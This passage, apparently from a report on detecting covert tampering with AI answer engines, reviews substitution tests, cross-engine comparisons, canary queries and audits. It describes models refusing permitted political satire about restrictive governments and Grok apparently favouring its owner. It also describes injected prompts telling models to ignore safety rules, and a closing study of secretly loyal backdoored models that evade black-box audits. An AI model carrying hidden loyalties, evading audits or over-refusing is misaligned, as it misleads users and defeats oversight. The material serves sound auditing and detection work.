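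On an updated version of TinyChange, this test reached an overall accuracy of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Model equality testing, also at temperature zero, came close to that overall accuracy only at $67 a year. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

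The method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning. The reasoning comes before the answer, so the tester could not see the first word of the model's output. Consumer chatbots also often hide or summarise reasoning, and they rarely let users set the temperature.

### Comparing a reseller with the genuine model

Several newer tests are meant to catch resellers who advertise an expensive model but supply a cheaper one for some or all requests. Three of them use quite different methods.

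The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues requires a copy of the genuine model. For each of 100 ordinary user messages, the tester gets one answer from the reseller and 100 from the copy, then uses the copy to score all 101 by how predictable their wording is. If the reseller is using the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from most to least predictable. Ranks that cluster at one end or in the middle are evidence of a different model. A dishonest reseller would have difficulty spotting the test because each message looks ordinary and is sent only once. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a reseller who knew the method.

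*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also uses a copy of the model, but is designed to allow for legitimate differences in how companies run it. One company may use a higher temperature than another, or discourage the model from repeating itself. Such settings tend to make all the answers a little more or less predictable, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to write. The tester first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The test raises an alarm if the count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

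*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires only access to the genuine model through its official interface, not a copy of it. The method tries questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical, and keeps those the model answers consistently, whether right or wrong. Other models often get different facts right or make different mistakes.

Fang and colleagues kept 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they asked these questions again, the model contradicted its earlier answers on about three of them, or 1.3%. Because that count is small, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%, and the test uses this upper limit. A reseller whose answers differ on 12 of the 224 questions passes, because a 4.4% rate would produce 12 or more differences nearly 30% of the time. A reseller with 30 differences fails, because the same rate would produce that many less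 than once in a million audits. These counts are equivalent to the mismatch rates found at two real resellers, 5.4% and 13.4%.

| Test | Reference | Requests or questions | Alarms for the genuine model | Alarms for altered or substituted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Copy of the weights | 100 | 6 to 9% of trials on different hardware | 39 to 64% for 4-bit quantisation and 5 to 13% for 8-bit, averaged over all shares of altered answers |
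| Mei and colleagues | Copy of the weights | 200 | At most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of answers substituted |
| Fang and colleagues | Official interface | 105 to 681 | 0 of 16 | 155 of 155, with all answers substituted |

Comparing the rows does not show which test is best, because each team set itself a different task. Detecting a complete replacement of the model is much easier than detecting a closely related model that supplies one answer in ten. In one setting, Mei and colleagues' test caught the previous release of the same model at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers.

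Other tests use even simpler questions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours, because different models tend to pick different options. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses a similar test on 165 models. With about 120 one-token replies, the test wrongly flags the genuine model 10.6% of the time and fails to detect a different model equally often.

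### The treatment of system prompts

A reseller may have a good reason to add a system prompt, such as making a model act as a customer service assistant. A test for a cheaper substitute model should therefore be unaffected by such prompts. Fang and colleagues ran their test with several role prompts, temperatures and sets of retrieved documents. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials with the genuine model, while model equality testing raised 29. *AgentProv* (2026) also warns that tests based on written answers can wrongly flag honest companies that add system prompts, and proposes comparing which software tools a model selects.

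A hidden system prompt is one of the most important kinds of covert tampering to detect. Many of those 29 false alarms would be useful warnings if the added instructions favoured a politician. A test like Fang and colleagues' could show that an engine still runs on the same model but miss a sentence in the system prompt that skews its answers about fluoride, because that sentence would hardly affect the boiling points the model recalls.

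The tests that use a copy of the model are more sensitive to added instructions. When Zhu and colleagues secretly added prompts telling a model to ignore its safety rules, their test caught them 86 to 90% of the time, averaged over all shares of affected answers. Those prompts were drastic, and a single sentence about one topic might not measurably affect ordinary conversation. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, Mei and colleagues' test flagged a company that openly adds its own system prompt. But the test adjusts for any shift that resembles a change of temperature, so it might partly cancel out a mild alteration that affects every answer.

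A difference in temperature is safer to ignore because it does not normally favour one side. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test called IRIS, in which a small temperature change triggered an alarm only 8% of the time. Because temperature alone is unlikely to cause an alarm, a tester can spend more effort on other causes.

### Limits for a dominant proprietary engine

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders have no trusted copy of them. This rules out the tests by Zhu and by Mei and colleagues. Fang and colleagues' test treats the official interface as the standard, so it can expose a dishonest reseller but not a provider that has altered the official model. A tester can still use any of the other tests to compare a provider's service with a baseline recorded from it before the tampering. Cryptographic proof of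 which model is running could address part of this problem, but only with the provider's cooperation.

Logprobs are also scarce. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints through the marketplace OpenRouter, and only 164 returned logprobs, including those for all the available xAI models and several from OpenAI. A provider can withdraw this access or make it more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 fragments from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked the one-fragment requests there, but not on OpenAI's own interface. A provider could also recognise a repeated test prompt and return stored results.

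Ordinary maintenance sets off the most sensitive tests. New hardware, faster software or a repaired fault can change the probabilities, and none of these tests can identify the cause by itself. Faults can also last for weeks. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a provider makes one harmless change a month and someone tampers with the model once in ten years, a test that detects every change will flag 120 harmless changes for each case of tampering. A tamperer can hide the skew even better by including it in an announced new version, because everyone then expects the test to find a change.

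The tests may also examine the wrong system, because a developer interface usually leaves out the consumer product's system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite the 2025 Grok incidents as a reason to monitor models, but those incidents involved instructions given to the bot on X, so logprob tracking of xAI's developer interface would probably have missed them. Model equality testing needs only text, so a tester can run it through a consumer chatbot instead. Collecting ten answers to each of 25 prompts takes 250 new conversations per check, with web search and memory switched off where possible. With search off, the test can't detect tampering with the choice of sources.

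These tests are most useful for dating a change and narrowing down where it happened. If logprob tracking detects an unannounced change three days before a referendum, a tester can immediately repeat the questions about the referendum and ask the provider for an explanation. If the consumer chatbot's answers about the referendum shift while tests of the developer interface show no change, the cause is more likely to be the system prompt, search results or output filters than the weights. This inference assumes that both services use the same model, which the tester may be unable to verify.

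## Comparing the answers of rival engines

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a leading proprietary model, but they can compare an engine with its rivals. In a cross-model check, the tester puts the same questions to several engines on the same day, scores the slant of every answer with the same judge, and looks for an engine whose scores differ from the others'. The check doesn't require earlier answers for comparison, so it can reveal a skew that has been there since launch.

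Suppose a tester asks four engines 100 times each whether to keep fluoride in drinking water. Three give 68, 71 and 74 answers in favour, and the fourth gives 41. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, but a different search supplier, an openly stated policy or plain inaccuracy could. Error rates vary considerably between engines. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

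An engine that disagrees with its rivals may be less slanted than they are. In 2025, the software-testing company Promptfoo compared Grok 4 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to its report, *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Grok tended to disagree where the others agreed, but all four models were left of centre and Grok was one of the two closest to neutral.

### Voting recommendations in nearly 500 races

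Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the research team Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, found extreme disagreement between GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 over whom to vote for in races for Congress and state governor. The prompt in their study, *Ask a Model to Take a Side*, named the race but not the candidates, and demanded one name without hedging. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that the team used the developer interfaces with web search on, and asked about each of 479 races three times. The counts below come from Convovo's published data.

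| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Chose someone else | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |

IBTimes UK's headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) is slightly wrong. Grok chose Republicans in 92% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, but in only 66% of all its answers. GPT chose Democrats in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate and 75% of all its answers.

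Grok and GPT used different sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok referred to a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, to X in 41% and to the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Some of the outlets GPT used have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK, so commercial contracts may be one innocent reason that engines differ.

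Convovo then turned web search off for 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, chose one Republican and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was largely in its weights, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and found. The evidence is fairly good for GPT but weaker for Grok, because a refusal does not show which party a model would have favored. In a larger test without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races and GPT in 43. The prompt in that test also listed the candidates' names and parties, so the results can't be attributed to the lack of search alone.

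The researchers also noticed that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) that they had not written and could not read or remove. The hidden text could be a political instruction or a routine explanation of how to use the search tool, and its existence is not evidence for either.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which it says is objective by default in political conversations. Both consumer apps did refuse Convovo's question, although Parikh said simple prompts bypassed the refusals and produced similar recommendations. Neither 林 nor Begeek reports a reply from xAI.

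Other tests of Grok gave different results. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet. A year earlier, the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok had recommended Democrats when the site uploaded sample ballots. Grok's lean may have changed in that year, or it may depend on the wording of the request. We can't tell which, because nobody asked Grok Convovo's questions in 2025.

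Comparing only two engines also can't identify which one is the outlier. GPT and Grok leaned in opposite directions by similar amounts, and the figures alone can't show whether either company intended it. An even split between the parties is not an obvious standard of neutrality either, since candidates differ from race to race.

### Comparing changes

A tester can avoid having to decide what neutral means by comparing how much each engine has changed. This is the difference-in-differences method that Google offered in the shopping case. If S is the suspected engine's average slant and Rᵢ is the average slant of rival i, the result D is:

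D = (S after − S before) − (1/n) × Σ (Rᵢ after − Rᵢ before)

The second part is the average change among the n rivals. Suppose a health agency publishes a worrying study of fluoride, and a month later a tester suspects somebody has altered engine A. The invented scores below run from −100 (entirely against fluoride) to +100 (entirely in favour).

| Engine | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
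| A (suspected) | +12 | −9 | −21 |
| B | +20 | +13 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −1 | −6 |
| D | +14 | +6 | −8 |

The rivals moved by −7 on average, a reasonable estimate of the effect of the news. Subtracting this from A's change gives −21 − (−7) = −14. Engine C was the least favourable to fluoride at the start, but this does not affect the comparison because C's lean hardly changed relative to the others.

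If each average comes from 100 answers with a standard deviation of 30 points, D has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of 4.9 points. Randomness in the answers would produce a gap of 14 or more points about once in 230 comparisons. If engine A had moved by only 10 points, a simple before-and-after test would still have found a significant change at the 5% threshold. The comparison of changes would have given −3, well within chance, and the tester would have correctly attributed most of the shift to the news.

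That calculation covers only the randomness of individual answers. Engines also drift for reasons other than tampering, and the tester can measure how much by calculating D for every week of the past year. An ordinary week has about a 2% chance of producing the most extreme of the 52 values. Calculating D for each of the four engines would be much less informative, because one of them is always the most extreme.

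An update to one rival can distort the average change among rivals. If engine D had moved by −28 instead of −8, the average would have been nearly −14, which would have halved A's unexplained shift. Using the median change, which stays at −7, prevents this as long as most rivals have only responded to the news. A change of format can also disrupt the comparison. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that around 2 February 2026, in the middle of its study, Google's AI began to return lists of links instead of written summaries. A judge scoring slant would have had no prose to score, so the comparison would have had to exclude Google.

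The method also assumes that, without tampering, all the engines would have responded similarly to the news. Miyazaki and Thompson's results give reason to doubt this. Over half of Claude's citations were to news, while GPT took about a quarter of its citations from government websites and almost a fifth from candidates' own sites. A scandal that fills the newspapers for a week would therefore probably change Claude's answers more than GPT's, even if nobody had tampered with either. The tester can check the assumption against the engines' responses to earlier news on the same subject, and leave out rivals that responded differently. Political lean alone is no reason to leave out an openly partisan engine, such as Arya from the social network Gab, which the *Washington Post* included in a comparison described in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions,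 analysis shows*.

This kind of comparison needs years of dated answers from several engines. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* comes close, with 274,931 answers about that year's races from daily tests of consumer AI products. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, examined change more roughly by giving political quizzes to seven chatbots. They identified Grok as the one noticeable exception in how the chatbots had developed. xAI had openly set out to change Grok's politics, so that result offers little evidence about covert tampering.

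### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

Most engines can share a skew, which makes the engines without it the outliers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides an example. The Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each place, such as the leader and the government, and repeated every request five times. They also asked for opinions and material about violence, which brought the total to 13,524 answers.

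On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, so the law where the user was does not explain the difference. When the researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions instead, the models refused 41% of the requests for both groups. A test that asked only for opinions would have missed the gap in refusals.

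Refusal rates varied widely among the ten models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 0% and 30%. Grok 4 Fast and one other model refused nothing, so a tester looking for outliers would have flagged the two models that treated every government alike.

It is also surprising that both DeepSeek models refused less often than Claude Sonnet 4. The Board's text gives DeepSeek-R1 refusal rates of 4% for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones, and DeepSeek-V3 rates of 7% and 35%. A table elsewhere in the document matches the text only if somebody swapped the labels of the DeepSeek and Gemini models, but the finding holds with either set of figures. It doesn't show that DeepSeek is more open about China in general. The Board ran the models on American cloud services with the optional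 filters off, whereas DeepSeek's own app may add filters, and writing a flyer is a different task from answering a factual question. Refusal rates also don't capture rewritten text, as in Dai and colleagues' test of DeepSeek on Taiwan.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain the difference, but a general caution about anything involving China might, whether it came from the training data or from a deliberate choice.

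The models' own explanations don't reliably show why they refuse some requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, on the ground that it could not criticise any specific political leader, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board could not determine the cause and lists biased training data, side effects of safety training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the findings with the US Federal Trade Commission's concern that AI companies may secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Only deliberate restrictions would count as covert tampering, and refusal rates can't distinguish them from the other two possible causes.

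### Agreement between engines that are not independent

Agreement among five engines is much stronger evidence than one engine's answer if each reached its answer independently. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of giving a skewed answer on some subject. If the causes are independent, all five will be skewed once in 100,000 cases. If half of each engine's risk comes from something they share, such as a popular but misleading web page, all five will be skewed in about one case in 20, so asking the other four adds little.

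Measurements suggest that models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Leading answer engines run on models of that kind. However, the test questions had agreed right answers, and nobody knows whether models share political slant to the same degree.

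Engines can also give the same skewed recommendation because of the sources they use. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which five AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers traced this result to the sources the models could access. Because all five models agreed, comparing their answers would not have revealed the skew.

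Engines rely on the same pages more for some questions than for others. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources, which makes it harder for one altered page to change every engine's answer. But in the States United study, Wikipedia accounted for 12.3% of 3,481 links, and it dominated the answers about candidates. Different pages may also repeat the same claim.

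Governments can shape what models learn without approaching any AI company. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) summarises a study published in *Nature* that May, which found that American models absorb state influence from text in other languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had done this on purpose to influence chatbots. A tester could ask each engine the same question in several languages and compare how much the answers differ, but if the engines all learned from the same state media, their answers will differ by a similar amount.

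Comparing changes across engines does not reveal tampering that shifts them all in the same way. If a government pressed every provider to soften its answers about a war in the same week, subtracting the rivals' change would remove the evidence. A tester can reduce this risk by including engines from several countries, since a government has less power over foreign companies. The tester can also save a copy of an open-weight model and give it the same questions every week, along with that day's search results. The saved model's answers can change with the news, but no provider can secretly alter its weights or instructions. If all the commercial engines shift and the saved model does not, the tester has reason to suspect a cause other than the news. This method would not detect tampering by a search supplier that skewed the results for everyone.

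### Companies that test their rivals

Outsiders can run some tests that the providers themselves developed. In November 2025 Anthropic released an automated test of political even-handedness and used it to score its own models and those of its competitors. The test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending water fluoridation and one for an essay attacking it, and a grader checks whether the model helps both sides equally well. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic published the questions and the grader's instructions, so anyone can repeat the test or write new pairs. New pairs are better for detecting tampering, because a tamperer could leave the answers to the published ones unchanged.

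A company that scores its competitors has an interest in the result. Anthropic did not rank itself first on even-handedness, which counts against crude favouritism, but it also chose what to measure. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the evaluation also recorded how often models acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 led on that measure with 46%, ahead of Grok 4 at 34%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, only a point behind Opus on even-handedness, scored 28%. Fortune (2025) adds that Anthropic had trained Claude for political neutrality and rewritten its system prompt to ask for neutral terms and no unsolicited opinions. Claude may therefore have been better prepared than some rivals for this definition of fairness.

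Anthropic also had to choose a grader. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the worst score. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic's reading seems reasonable, but it means that Llama's low score depends partly on how a competitor of Meta defines even-handedness. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reduced this problem by having judges from both Anthropic and OpenAI rate every answer.

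A model that scores high for even-handedness can still lean strongly on other tasks. For example, it can write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one when it has to choose. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, and a year later Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in nearly all the races where it chose anyone, though the two results come from different versions and different tasks.

Rival providers could contribute more than a published test. OpenAI or Google could easily afford monitoring on the scale of Cen and colleagues' election study, which is expensive for many academics. A provider can also privately train a slant into its own leading model to learn what the altered answers look like, whereas academics can do this only with open-weight models. Because a provider has a complete record of its own updates, it can tell whether a gap between the two engines opened because its own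 engine changed. It also has a commercial reason to look for tampering, since the rival's customers might switch to its engine.

A rival provider also has reasons to stay silent. If it exposes a competitor, it can expect the same scrutiny in return, and it gains little by revealing a skew that its own engine shares. Contracts are another obstacle. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 forbid users to extract output from its services automatically or use it to develop competing models. Read literally, the first ban covers a script that questions the consumer chatbot, whoever runs it. The second does not forbid comparing answers, but a rival that stores a million of them may have to prove that it never trained on them. Testing through the paid developer interface avoids the problem with scripts, but it does not test the consumer product.

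A competitor's accusation is easy to dismiss as marketing, so a provider that found a suspicious shift in a rival's answers could give its questions and scoring code to a university or a newspaper. That organization could repeat the test from its own accounts, use a judge from a third company, and ask the accuser's engine the same questions.

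## Canary queries and tampering that avoids them

A canary query is a question that a tester plants because a tampered engine would answer it differently from an honest one. Comparing rival engines often leads to an argument about which answer is fair, but a tester can avoid much of that argument by asking questions that an honest engine would answer predictably. The tester can ask about a settled fact, ask the same question about two different people, or ask about something made up for the test.

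### Settled facts

A useful canary query asks about a fact that somebody would want changed. Nobody gains from a false answer about the boiling point of water, so a correct one is no evidence that other answers haven't been tampered with. Journalists used a canary query on America.gov when they asked who had won the 2020 election. In a town voting on fluoride, a tester could ask whether the local water contains more fluoride than the law allows and check the answer against the water company's published measurements.

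Answers to questions of settled fact vary little by chance. Suppose an untouched engine answers the question about the legal limit correctly 999 times in 1,000. Three or more wrong answers in a round of 20 would then occur by chance only about once in 900,000 rounds, so a tester who saw three could be nearly certain that something had changed. Answers to questions of opinion vary much more. If 70% of an engine's answers favour keeping fluoride, 11 or fewer in a round of 20 will do so by chance alone about one time in nine.

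The tester has to measure the ordinary error rate first. At the 14% rate reported earlier for chatbots' answers about how to vote, three wrong answers in 20 would be normal.

These canaries mainly catch crude tampering, because a careful tamperer can slant an answer by selection and leave every checkable fact alone.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two questions that differ only in the person, party or company they name. If the name shouldn't affect the answer, the tester can compare the two answers without knowing the ideal answer to either question.

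Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk's mention radically impacts Grok's answers* reports that users showed Grok the same claim about the fall of Rome, attributed to Bill Gates in one version and Elon Musk in the other, and got very different verdicts. The design is sound, but a few exchanges can't rule out chance.

The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* used more repetition, asking many models ten times each to pick their favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four heads of technology companies. Nearly every model picked Gandhi, but Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 picked Musk all ten times, which chance can't explain. However, Grok's answers openly gave Musk's leadership of xAI as a reason, and picking him in a multiple-choice game does not show that its answers about policy favour him.

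In an invented example of a fuller test, Anna Reyes runs the company that owns an engine, Clara Moss runs a rival company, and the tester suspects that the engine agrees too readily with Reyes.

1. The tester collects 200 common misconceptions that have nothing to do with either woman. One question reads: "I heard that Anna Reyes thinks you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Is she right?" Its partner changes only the name.
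2. The tester asks all 400 questions in random order over the same few days, each in a new conversation.
3. Before an AI judge reads the answers, a program replaces both names with "the speaker". The judge records whether the engine accepted each claim.
4. The tester sorts the 200 pairs by result.

| | Accepted from Moss | Rejected from Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from Reyes | 12 | 29 |
| Rejected from Reyes | 9 | 150 |

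McNemar's test uses only the 38 pairs in which the engine treated the two women differently, because the other 162 can't reveal favouritism. If the name made no difference, each of those 38 would be as likely to favour Moss as Reyes. A split at least as uneven as 29 to 9, in either direction, would then occur about once in 600 tries.

The engine might accept unusually few false claims from Moss rather than unusually many from Reyes, so the tester repeats the questions with four other executives. The tester also puts the original pairs to rival engines. If those engines also accept more false claims from Reyes, she may simply have a better reputation on the web. If the other four executives get about the same results as Moss, and the rival engines treat Reyes and Moss alike, the tester concludes that this engine accepts about 20% of false claims from the boss of the company that owns it and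 about 10% from the other executives.

That verdict shows favouritism, but not that anyone intended it. The model may defer to the head of the company that owns it without being instructed to, as Grok 4 seems to have done when it looked up Musk's posts. Matched pairs are also weaker evidence when the answer should depend on the named people's records, as it would if the model were asked to criticise each of them.

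### How Google caught Bing

Made-up items can reveal where a system gets its information. Google used them to test Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Explaining the test, Google engineer Matt Cutts compared the method to a map maker drawing a fake street to see whether anyone copies it, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Google Execs Tussle over Bing Accusations*.

Search Engine Land's *Google* reports that around May 2010, Google noticed that Bing was unusually good at finding the right page for rare misspellings. For example, a search for "torsoraphy" returned Wikipedia's article on tarsorrhaphy, a type of eyelid surgery, although Bing had not corrected the spelling. In October, Google also saw a marked rise in the overlap between the two engines' top ten results, but Microsoft later said it had introduced a new ranking algorithm that month, which could also explain the rise.

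Google therefore wrote code to place a chosen page at the top of its own results for about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag". Before the test, these queries had returned either nothing or a few poor matches on both engines. CBS News' *"Hiybbprqag?" How Google Tripped Up Microsoft* quotes Google's account of the set-up. The planted pages did not contain the nonsense words, and no links connected the two, so a search engine had no legitimate basis for matching them.

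Twenty Google engineers took home laptops with a fresh copy of Windows. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with Suggested Sites and the Bing Toolbar switched on, both of which could send Microsoft data about the pages a user visited. From 17 December 2010 they searched Google for the nonsense words and clicked the planted results. By 31 December Bing was showing some of the same pages. For example, a Bing search for "hiybbprqag" led to a page about seating at a Los Angeles theatre. Bing returned seven to nine of the roughly 100 planted matches, depending on when Google checked.

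Google published its findings on 1 February 2011. Microsoft called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt" in its first response, which Time's *Search Engine Fight* (2011) reproduces. In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi denied that Bing copied any competitor and accused Google of click fraud, which means faking clicks to mislead a ranking system. He acknowledged that Bing used anonymous browsing records, but said they were only one of more than a thousand inputs.

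Harry Shum, who led Bing's development, gave a fuller defence in Search Engine Land's *Bing*. He said that Bing watched users rather than copying Google. When people searched on any site, including Amazon and eBay, Bing noted which page they visited next and treated it as a possible answer. The data included Google's results because so many people searched on Google.

The test left little doubt that clicks on Google could change Bing's results, which is all Cutts claimed for it in *My thoughts on this week's debate*. It could not show whether Bing singled Google out, because the engineers clicked only on Google's results. As a control, a commenter on Cutts's post suggested putting made-up words on unrelated websites, clicking links there in the same browser, and checking whether those matches appeared in Bing too. Cutts also had evidence from a Microsoft research paper, which described working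 out how search engines' web addresses record spelling corrections and extracting about three million corrections from browser logs. The paper makes it more plausible that Bing used Google's corrections deliberately, but it doesn't show how Bing's live rankings worked.

More than 90% of the planted matches did not appear in Bing's results, even though Bing had almost no other information about those queries. Microsoft said the evidence was often too thin for its algorithm to use. If every canary has a 9% chance of appearing, a tester who plants only ten will see none of them 39% of the time. The tester would need to plant 32 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding nothing with a few canaries is therefore weak evidence that there was no tampering.

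### Made-up items for answer engines

Reddit used a similar trap on Perplexity. In its complaint to a federal court in New York, Reddit (2025) compared the trap to marked bills used to catch bank robbers. According to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies*, Perplexity had claimed not to use Reddit's data, though its answers continued to cite the site. Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and within hours Perplexity's engine was producing the post's content. Reddit alleges that the other three defendants collect its material from Google's results pages by disguising their software as ordinary users.

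PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* quotes Perplexity's reply that it has never trained AI models on content. This doesn't rebut the evidence from the test post, because an engine can retrieve and quote a page without training on it. If Reddit's account is right, the post is strong evidence that Perplexity was getting Reddit content through Google, but it doesn't show whether Perplexity's answers are slanted.

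A tester could adapt the method to look for a hidden block on a source. A newspaper that suspects an engine has begun to ignore it could print a made-up six-letter word as the answer to a readers' competition, while another newspaper of similar size and popularity prints a different one. The tester then asks the engine for each competition's answer 20 times. If the engine finds the second word 18 times and the first word never, something is keeping the first newspaper's page out. The cause might be a secret rule or the newspaper's own settings for web crawlers, so the tester has to check those settings first.

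The answer should be something the engine could not guess, because language models often make up answers when they have no information. There are about 309 million possible six-letter strings, so a correct guess is very unlikely. Each word works for only a short time, because once other websites repeat it, an engine can find it without visiting the newspaper.

### How many questions to ask

When testers don't know which subject a tamperer has chosen, they can draw canaries at random from a large pool of questions. Let p be the share of questions in the pool that the tampering affects. One random question misses the tampering with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

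P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of questions affected | Chance of a hit with 1,000 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | About 30,000 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p questions.

An affected answer is useful only if the tester recognises it. If tampering affects 0.1% of questions, a set of 3,000 will include three affected ones on average. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of normal answers, the tester will also have about 150 false leads. And if the judge flags only one skewed answer in five, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95% to 45%, and getting back to 95% takes about 15,000 questions.

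When the tampering reverses a settled fact, repeating each flagged question a few more times will rule out most false leads. Subtle changes take many more answers to detect. Noticing a drop from 70% to 60% takes 700 answers per question, so testing all 3,000 questions would take 2.1 million.

Drawing test questions from a better pool usually takes less effort than asking more of them. If one in a million of all the questions people ask is about a particular town's fluoride vote, the tester would need about three million random questions to be fairly sure of including one. If one in 100 questions about local votes in that region is about the fluoride vote, about 300 questions from that pool are enough. The tester should therefore concentrate on subjects where somebody has both the motive and the access to tamper. Even a well-chosen pool is unlikely to contain a backdoor's secret code word.

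### An audit of secretly loyal models

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave auditors five levels of prior knowledge to measure how much it helps to know what to look for. Each altered model was secretly loyal to one politician but showed this loyalty only in certain circumstances.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection by fixed techniques |
|---|---|---|
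| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | The circumstances in which the loyalty appears, but not the beneficiary | 0% |
| 4 | The beneficiary, but not the circumstances | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | Both | Confirms a known loyalty rather than finding one |

The fixed techniques used prepared prompts. In the simplest, the auditor asked the model directly whom it served. In others, the auditor wrote the opening words of a confession, or of the model's supposedly private notes, and let the model continue. The auditor could also remove the usual chat format, or let the model write both sides of a conversation. Consumer chatbots generally allow only the direct question.

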